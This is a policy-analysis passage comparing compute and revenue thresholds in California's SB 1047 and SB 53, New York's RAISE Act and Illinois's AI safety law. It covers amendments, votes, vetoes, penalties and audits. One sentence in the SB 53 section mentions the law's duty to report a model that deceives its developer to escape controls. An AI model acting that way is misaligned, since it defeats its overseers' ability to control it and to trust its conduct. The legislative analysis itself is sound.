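The legislature published amended versions of the bill on six dates between 20 March and 5 June 2024, so anyone could follow changes to the threshold. EU negotiators had changed their threshold in private.

The California Legislature's draft of 5 June made the largest change to the threshold. Until then, the bill covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The June draft deleted the second criterion and added the $100 million test to the first.

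| | Before 5 June 2024 | Draft of 5 June | Bill as passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | The same until 2027, then the agency's compute figure and more than $100 million |
| When a fine-tuned model counts as new | No figure | Fine-tuning takes more than 25% of the original compute | Fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
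| What the developer must show or do | Reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability | Give reasonable assurance that there is none | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk |

The deleted clause accounted for better algorithms, which weaken any fixed compute threshold. It would have covered a model trained with only 2 × 10^25 operations if that model matched a 2024 model trained with 10^26. It would also have covered more and cheaper models every year, and their developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training. The same amendment replaced the clause with a dollar test, which would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper.

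The change to the fine-tuning test made the law easier to apply. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model knows how much compute it has used itself, but it may not know how much went into the original, so it may not be able to calculate 25 per cent of that amount. The EU's guidelines, published a year later, still used a proportion, which they set at one third.

By August, the bill had lost two other clauses from the June draft. One had forbidden developers to start training a covered model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, so the prohibition now applied to use and release instead of training. The other, a "limited duty exemption", had freed developers from most of the duties if they could give reasonable assurance that their model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. This exemption was close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler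 recommend. It was also demanding, because developers had to certify it under penalty of perjury. The final bill dropped the perjury clause along with the exemption, so all the duties applied to every covered model, though under a softer standard of care.

The printed drafts show what changed but not who asked for the changes, though the dollar figures match Wiener's defense of the bill. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), he stressed that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most smaller start-ups.

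### The campaign and the votes

The bill mattered well beyond California because Congress had passed nothing similar. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, writes that it would have set a de facto national standard, and that this prospect led the technology industry to lobby intensely against it. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among its Silicon Valley opponents. The exemption for small firms would not have helped OpenAI, one of the few companies likely to train a model above the threshold.

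The bill divided both companies and politicians. Anthropic, another leading developer, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though West Hawaii Today reported that the company still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous". Elon Musk, who runs an AI company as well as Tesla, supported it. Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic member of Congress from Wiener's city, criticised it as a threat to innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

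The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). JURIST reported the vote as 49 to 15. Of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning, 13 did not vote. Time entries in the *Assembly Daily Journal* show that the presentation, any debate and the vote together took no more than 15 minutes, on a day when members dealt with dozens of bills. The Senate gave final approval the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to an encyclopaedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

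Fifteen minutes is very little time for a law on catastrophic risk, but committees had been working on the bill since spring. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a version that already required safeguards from developers, placed duties on suppliers of computing power and set up a state body to oversee them. Members of both houses then voted on a text that contained the compute figures, the dollar figures and the ban. They had a clearer choice than members of the European Parliament, who approved the 10^25 threshold as one line in an Act about all kinds of AI.

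### Newsom's reasons

Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill in his public letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He also accepted that California might have to act alone. His objections concerned which models the bill covered.

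The best-known objection in the governor's veto message is that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. This is largely right as a description of the bill. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can bring in an individual model that falls below the threshold. SB 1047 contained no such power, and the agency could not lower the $100 million test. A small model trained on biological data and good at designing pathogens would have escaped entirely. The closest the bill came to covering such a model was a clause protecting employees who reported that one posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

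The argument is weaker as a reason for a veto. Newsom gave no example of a small model as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and wrote only that such models "may emerge". If they did, the state would need an additional rule for them, but that would not be a reason to leave the largest models without one. Zvi Mowshowitz attacked this passage in particular in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary on the message. The argument is also in tension with Newsom's other concern, that the bill might curtail innovation, because a law that reached small models would burden many more developers, including the start-ups that the dollar test was meant to protect. Newsom treated the bill's narrow reach as its main defect, although Wiener had presented it as the main reassurance to business.

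SB 1047's supporters needed to claim only that the most capable models were, for the time being, the most likely source of catastrophic harm. The objection would have had more force against a claim that the bill made AI safe in general. The supporters' claim could become false as algorithms improve, and the performance clause deleted in June would have given some protection against that, at least for general-purpose models.

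Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill would indeed have required a protocol and an audit even for a large model that only summarised documents, though the limited duty exemption might have spared such a model if it had stayed in the bill. But regulating uses works badly for general-purpose models, as the EU's experience had shown. Once a company releases such a model, users decide whether to summarise a document or plan an attack with it. Mowshowitz therefore argues that the law must make sure developers build such systems safely, since nobody can enforce restrictions on use against all their users.

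Newsom's third complaint was that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but not the provision meant to keep the bill current, which required yearly revision of the compute figures to reflect technological developments and scientific literature. He also did not make the fair objection that the fixed dollar test partly disabled this mechanism. However, the bill contained no analysis showing why 10^26 was the right place to start.

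In his veto letter, Newsom mentioned the safeguards and policies the bill required, but not its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It is therefore unclear from the letter whether he objected to a legislated limit on risk or only to how the bill chose which companies to cover.

Wiener replied that companies building an extremely powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported, and that Congress was paralysed. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quotes him as calling the veto a setback for those who believe in oversight of massive corporations. His first point was the stronger one, because the veto left large models without any comparable rule in California, whatever such a rule might have missed.

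### An elected governor against an elected legislature

The case for calling the veto a failure of representation is that the governor alone stopped a bill that 78 elected legislators had voted for. They had voted on a specific text, after months of published amendments. Opponents who could not persuade most of the 120 legislators needed to persuade only the governor, so the lobbying described by Brice could succeed without changing a vote in either house. That does not prove that lobbying caused the veto, since Newsom gave reasons of his own and some of them were sound.

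On the other hand, voters statewide elect the governor, and California's constitution gives him a part in making every law. He can reject a bill but cannot rewrite its threshold, so he could not keep the ban and change which models it covered. He must also send his objections to the legislature, which forces him to argue in public. The negotiators in Brussels made no such public argument when they replaced 10^26 with 10^25.

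The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, enough for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. The 13 Assembly members who were present that day but did not vote could have made up the difference. The legislature did not override the veto.

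On that view the veto was a normal part of representative government, but it was a poor way to settle whether the state should have a red line, because Newsom did not mention the ban on unreasonable risk. The legislature could still try again with a bill he would sign. On the day of the veto Newsom announced that academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would lead an analysis of the risks and capabilities of leading models, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". It dropped the ban but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, which Newsom had criticised.

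## California's SB 53: the legislature keeps control of the definition

The academics Newsom turned to after his veto published their final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote the text. They took no position on any bill. Wiener based SB 53 on their advice, and business groups that wanted the bill changed also quoted the report in their objections.

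### What the working group said about thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by whether they measure the developer (such as its staff or revenue), the resources used to build the model (including training compute), the model (such as its test results) or its impact (such as its number of users). By default, they advise choosing the quantity closest to the law's purpose. For example, a legislature that wants to spare start-ups can use revenue, while tests of dangerous capabilities better suit one that is worried about misuse.

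They then consider how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does best on timing. User numbers, for example, exist only after release, too late for rules on how a developer handles its training data. Compute does less well on outside checking. Outsiders may be able to repeat a capability test, but to verify compute they may need to monitor the developer's computing resources.

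The group gave several reasons for not using compute alone. Models that handle different media, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms can quickly make a threshold out of date. Compute also can't be used to predict how widely people will use a model. Relying on it has become harder because developers now use more compute when models answer questions, and train models on text written by other models.

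Two other recommendations bear on SB 53. The group cautioned against generic tests of company size because small firms can build influential and risky models, citing DeepSeek as an example. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the group's draft, agreed that numerical thresholds were particularly likely to become obsolete.

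### Two tests and two sets of duties

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. The definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results) or other material modification. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies.

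A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, if it has itself used or intends to use that much computing power. A start-up that adds 10^24 operations to another company's model of 2 × 10^26 therefore seems to fall outside the law. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes its affiliates' revenue, so a big company cannot escape the fuller duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

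*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, sets out the duties in the nearly final bill. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

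Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, in which they define their own risk thresholds. They must review the framework every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. Their reports on new models must summarise their risk assessments. Normally every three months, they must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

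Because of the revenue test, a company with revenue of $400 million could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations without being required to have a framework. The penalty described in the September analysis, up to $1 million per violation, also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that failed to publish its short report would apparently face no fine under that provision.

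### What changed on the way

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none on 28 May 2025. At that stage it was a whistleblower bill, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Wiener added the transparency duties in July, according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, so the unanimous vote is not evidence of what senators thought of those duties.

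The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12–0, and the privacy committee approved it 10–0. Comparing the privacy committee's first analysis, for a hearing on 16 July and also titled *SB 53* (2025), with the September analysis shows how the main provisions changed.

| | Wiener's text of 8 July | With the committee's July amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 with revenue over $100 million | Developers above 10^26 with revenue over $500 million |
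| Who can change the definition | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee added the audits and the $10 million penalty, which stayed in the bill for less than two months. The July analysis compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Bommasani and colleagues had also called independent risk assessment essential, so dropping the audits took the bill further from their advice.

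The September text lowered the maximum penalty for the worst violations but raised it for the mildest. Under the earlier text, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. An unknowing violation that created no such risk carried at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct it. The September text replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million, with the penalty depending on severity. Business groups complained that a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error".

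The September text also dropped a reporting duty that the committee had added in July. It would have required developers to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached a danger threshold in their own safety protocol, so the state would have learned of a dangerous capability before it caused harm. Under the final law, most reportable incidents involve actual harm, though developers must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

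Wiener's July text included a finding that briefly defended the compute threshold. It stated that 10^26 captured the current frontier and only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars". This explained which companies the threshold would cover, but not why their models were more dangerous than those below it. The committee's amendments deleted the finding but kept the number.

### Who asked for the changes

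According to the September analysis, the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the law was weaker after technology industry lobbying.

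The committee's analyses support that account, though they connect only some of the changes to particular groups. In July, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the Attorney General's power over the definition, to a definition of "employee" that included contractors, and to the amount of detail developers would have to publish. The September text removed that power and required less detailed disclosures. It also went further than the coalition had asked by leaving contractors without whistleblower protection; the coalition had suggested a new term that would cover both employees and contractors. The coalition had also asked for 60 days to correct violations and for a law based on a model's risk instead of the developer's size, but it got neither.

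The committee took the original $100 million revenue figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July. Neither analysis names anyone who asked to raise the figure to $500 million or to remove the audits. Anthropic is not listed among the bill's supporters in July but is in September, when it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of prescriptive technical rules.

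The committee justified the revenue test by citing the working group's doubts about compute thresholds. That was a selective reading, because the group had also cautioned against generic company-size tests, as the Chamber of Commerce coalition pointed out in September. But the committee wanted to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the group had itself suggested using revenue for that purpose. The test is a reasonable way to decide which companies can afford the fuller duties, but it identifies dangerous models poorly because lower revenue does not make a developer's model safer.

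Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) says the law "largely adopts" the working group's recommendations. That is a fair description of its provisions on public disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but a less accurate one for independent assessment and thresholds.

### Why the Attorney General lost the power

Under the July draft, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation starting in 2027, but only to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI. If he found that smaller or less advanced developers might pose a substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to report this to the legislature with a proposal, and could not have brought them under the law himself. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the power as a way to follow the working group's advice on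 keeping thresholds current.

The Chamber of Commerce coalition accepted that the law needed to adapt, but argued that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over whom the law covered. It warned against giving this power to bodies without subject expertise or adequate legislative oversight. It also pointed out that the draft allowed the Attorney General to update the definition every year but did not require him to examine the evidence. It suggested that annual review by a legislative committee might work better, but did not propose creating one.

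The charge of unchecked authority was too strong, given the limits in the draft. Californians also elect their Attorney General, so the change moved the decision from one statewide elected official to 120 legislators and the governor, who are elected too. The coalition was right, however, that the draft included no duty to review the evidence. The final law fixed this by requiring the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, though the department cannot change them.

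### How section 22757.14 works

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the procedure in full. By 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, the Department of Technology must review recent evidence and advise on any changes to the law's three key definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer). It must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
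- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it
- how simple that is to determine
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three closely follow the working group's practical tests. The first also requires the department to align its recommendation with any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. A federal threshold of 10^27 could therefore lead the department to recommend the same figure, even if Congress left California's law in force.

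The department then sends its report to the legislature, and its formal role ends. Changing the threshold requires a new bill, which both houses must pass and the governor must sign, unless the legislature overrides his veto. The law does not require members to vote on the recommendations or explain why they ignored them. If they do nothing, the threshold stays at 10^26.

According to the September analysis, the department can recommend criteria based on capabilities as well as a new threshold. Such criteria would meet the working group's request for a way to replace the metric. The analysis also mentions more efficient training, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

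The law firm Orrick expects pressure in the other direction. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the annual review as a response to "scope creep", the risk that more developers will cross a fixed threshold as computing advances. The statute gives this reading some support, because it directs the department to define a frontier model so that the term applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the leading companies all train with 10^27 operations, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 may no longer be at the frontier, however dangerous it is.

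The legislature knew about this gap. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a finding that models from smaller companies or companies behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed". The July draft would have required the Attorney General to warn the legislature if that happened, but section 22757.14 gives the Department of Technology no such duty.

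### The public's part in the first review

The California Department of Technology invited comments through an online form. Anyone could respond, personally or for an organisation. The form had a section for each of the three definitions and another for optional comments. The department set up a mailing list and planned information sessions on how to take part. It said it would review only comments submitted through the form before 1 June 2026.

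Anyone could respond, but it is hard to tell who did. The department said it might publish all the responses with respondents' names, but its page for the review contains no responses and no list of participants. The working group had not named the respondents to its own consultation either, though it reported more than 60 submissions on its draft, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

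The missing names matter because the department's advice could favour one group's views. A form about the definition of a frontier developer is likely to attract companies and advocacy groups that already follow the law closely. If the department publishes the responses with its report, legislators can compare its recommendations with what each group wanted. The state's tracker of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed annual deadlines up to 2039 but showed no report filed as of August 2026.

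### Democratic control or delay by design

SB 53 can be read as the more democratic arrangement because the legislature must adopt any update, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Members would have to vote on a specific change after public amendments and committee hearings, and voters could hold them responsible. Choosing a threshold also involves questions that expertise cannot settle, such as how much cost to impose on companies for a given reduction in risk.

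The law should also give legislators better evidence for that choice. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose authors include Cuéllar and a lead writer of the working group's report, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the safety incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. These summaries may help legislators judge whether the threshold is too high or too low. They will contain less information about models below the threshold, because developers do not have to report incidents involving those models.

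The other reading is that the procedure is slow by design, and the dates support it. The first round of public comments closed in June 2026. If the legislature acted on the resulting advice in 2027 and followed the same timetable as SB 53, a new threshold would take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. Erben and colleagues found that training compute doubles roughly every six months, and at that rate it would grow about ninefold in that time.

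Both readings are partly correct. The legislature has clear authority over the number, but the law makes it easy for members never to use that authority. If 10^26 is still the threshold in 2030, voters could not easily tell whether members had considered the evidence and kept it, or whether no bill had got through. The arrangement also favours those who prefer the existing figure, since they need to stop a bill at only one stage. Requiring a public hearing on each year's recommendations would have made inaction more visible while leaving the decision with elected members.

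Legislators do not have to wait for the department's advice, and two of them introduced bills on 7 December 2026, less than four weeks before its first report was due. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the privacy committee when it added the audits to SB 53, introduced AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research and development and let the government adjust the limits over time. If SB 27 passed, the legislature would be delegating control over how fast companies may develop AI, after refusing to let the Attorney General change a definition. The new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, three days after the department's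 deadline.

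## New York's RAISE Act, rewritten after passage, and the Illinois law that followed

On 12 June 2025, while California's legislature was still working on SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill banned large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of it with California's text. Illinois adopted the same definitions in July 2026, so three states have now enacted the same two figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

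### The bill that members passed

Miller (2025), in *New York lawmakers send frontier AI safety bill to governor for approval*, described the bill as modelled on California's vetoed SB 1047, and the definitions support this. The final print, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, the same two tests SB 1047 had used. The duties fell on "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

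New York also covered distilled models, which SB 1047 had not mentioned. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, which gives it similar abilities with much less computation, so a compute threshold alone misses such models. The RAISE Act counted a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24, a fourteenth of the main threshold. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill had no $5 million minimum.

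The clause had a narrower effect than it seems to, because only large developers had duties. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. In practice, the clause would mainly have affected the smaller models that leading companies distill from their own larger ones.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, install safeguards, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. Section 1421 forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion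 in damage. It had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Commentators disagreed about who would decide which risks were unreasonable. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, described the ban as covering a model that "the developer determines" to be too risky. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, published by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion", leaving legislators and their constituents little chance to weigh in. Under the bill, the attorney general could sue for a penalty or an injunction, but a court would have made the final decision about the risk. The objection is still right that members voted for a limit without defining "unreasonable".

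The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The RAISE Act let the attorney general seek penalties for any breach of section 1421, while SB 1047 tied its penalties to actual or imminent harm.

Even so, this version was weaker than the one Bores had introduced. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), his memo on the original bill said AI companies should be required to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. Before the June vote, amendments removed the outside review and the protection for employees. Bores's office said New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

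According to Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025), the bill's final print dates from 9 June, three days before both houses passed it. City & State New York (2025) reported "intense, last-minute lobbying" by technology companies, which failed to stop the bill. In a statement the day the bill passed, its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags and said that AI could still flourish if the largest companies had to have a safety plan (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025).

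### Signing a bill in order to change it

A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can negotiate chapter amendments with its sponsor and the legislature's leaders. The governor signs the bill as the two houses passed it, and the leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes. The changes may be technical corrections or, according to MultiState, "significant dilutions" of what members approved. In California, Newsom could only accept SB 1047 as passed or veto it.

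The legislature sent Hochul the RAISE Act on 9 December, six months after passing it. She reportedly threatened to veto it unless California's SB 53 replaced the entire text. Bores negotiated a compromise that used much of the California law but kept several of New York's provisions, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December.

Lawmakers introduced the second bill in early January 2026. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*. The Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

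Once Hochul signed the June text, it was law, and the changes she had negotiated depended on the legislature passing the second bill. Members could therefore have kept the ban on unreasonably risky models by defeating the amendment. But they had a strong reason not to, since a legislature that broke such a deal would struggle to get another from the same governor.

Read literally, the stricter June text was in force for about a week. It took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from Hochul's signature. The amendment postponing the start to 1 January 2027 became law eight days later.

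### What the second text kept

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the June text.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Covered if the compute cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
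| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on deploying an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
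| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under the amended act, no level of risk bars a company from releasing a model. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk and takes the results into account when deciding whether to deploy. The only remaining ban on deployment prohibits a large frontier developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and contacts and paid its share of the new office's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The amended act also omits the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction, though it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

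The distillation clause is gone as well, so a distilled model now counts only if it crosses 10^26 operations itself. A company can therefore train a large model, publish the required report on it, and then release a much cheaper copy with similar abilities without reporting on the copy.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the change from compute spending to revenue narrows the group of developers with extra obligations. The change does remove companies that have investors but few sales. If such a company spent $300 million training a frontier model, the June text would have given it every duty, including the ban. Under the amended act, it must publish a short report and disclose incidents, but the attorney general's penalties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

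Dropping the $100 million cost test also widened the law. That test, like the one in SB 1047, would have exempted models trained with only slightly more than 10^26 operations, and it would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. The amended act covers every model above 10^26 operations, though it places only light duties on developers with little revenue.

Some of New York's provisions survived the rewrite. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the state can charge large frontier developers for the cost of overseeing them. A repeat offender can owe up to $3 million, three times California's maximum, though that is only 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

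The new office can add to what companies must disclose, but it cannot change the compute threshold. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It gives the office no power over the definitions, which determine which companies the act covers. A rule that replaced 10^26 with another figure would contradict the act, so changing the threshold would take a new law. From 1 January 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with recommended updates to the act, "if any". California's law requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year against a list of factors, but New York's office does not have to consider the threshold in its reports.

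### What the second vote was worth

The legislature approved both texts, so its formal authority was never in question, but its members faced very different choices in the two votes. In June they could choose between a law with a limit on risk and no law. By January, Hochul had already given her signature in return for a finished deal, and members voted on the ban, the definitions, the penalties and the new office as one package, never on the ban by itself.

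Industry pressure on the bill is well documented, but the details are not. After the June vote, MultiState expected a "tsunami" of lobbying like the campaign against SB 1047, and City & State New York (2026) later listed the RAISE Act among several bills that the technology industry had targeted in 2025. Neither source links a particular amendment to a particular company. Opponents of SB 1047 would have wanted the lower penalties and the removal of the ban, but that is weak evidence about who asked Hochul for them.

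Industry also influenced New York's law indirectly, because Hochul used California's SB 53 as a model. New York adopted SB 53's revenue test and its $1 million maximum for first violations, figures that California's legislators had settled on while trying to address opponents' concerns. Companies that had won concessions in California therefore did not need to win them again in New York.

Hochul, like Newsom, had won a statewide election and could have vetoed the bill, and her bargain at least produced a law. But of the four points in Bores's original memo, the final act contains only the safety plan and the disclosure of incidents. The ban was not one of those points, but it was in the text that both houses passed, and it was removed without a public vote on whether New York should have such a ban.

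### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois legislators were considering several competing bills in the spring of 2026. One of them, SB 3444, would have shielded AI companies from liability for mass casualties, according to PPC Land. OpenAI supported it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's global affairs team testified that federal regulation was needed to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", but said state laws could help if they moved towards harmony with federal rules. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak. A competing bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when their models caused serious harm to children.

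Illinois passed its law by replacing the text of an unrelated bill. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a change to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, filed by Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen on 11 May 2026, replaced everything after the bill's formal opening with an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The new text passed both chambers within 16 days. A Senate committee backed it 13–0 on 13 May, the full Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

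Edly-Allen told the committee that the bill was meant to balance AI's promise and potential harms and was "not about stopping innovation", Rewind 93.5 reported. The bill does not ban the release of a dangerous model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and for a large frontier developer at $500 million in revenue. Like the other two states, Illinois counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total. Like New York, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

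The main addition is an independent audit. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

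Legislators in New York and California had dropped an audit requirement from their bills. California's audits would have started in 2030, two years later than those in Illinois. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The audit could therefore expose a company that ignored its own framework, but a company that followed a lax framework could still pass.

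Illinois does not require large developers to have a framework until 1 January 2028, the same day the audit duty begins, so the first audits may have little to examine. This hardly matters for companies that already publish a framework under California's law, because auditors can review two years of practice under it.

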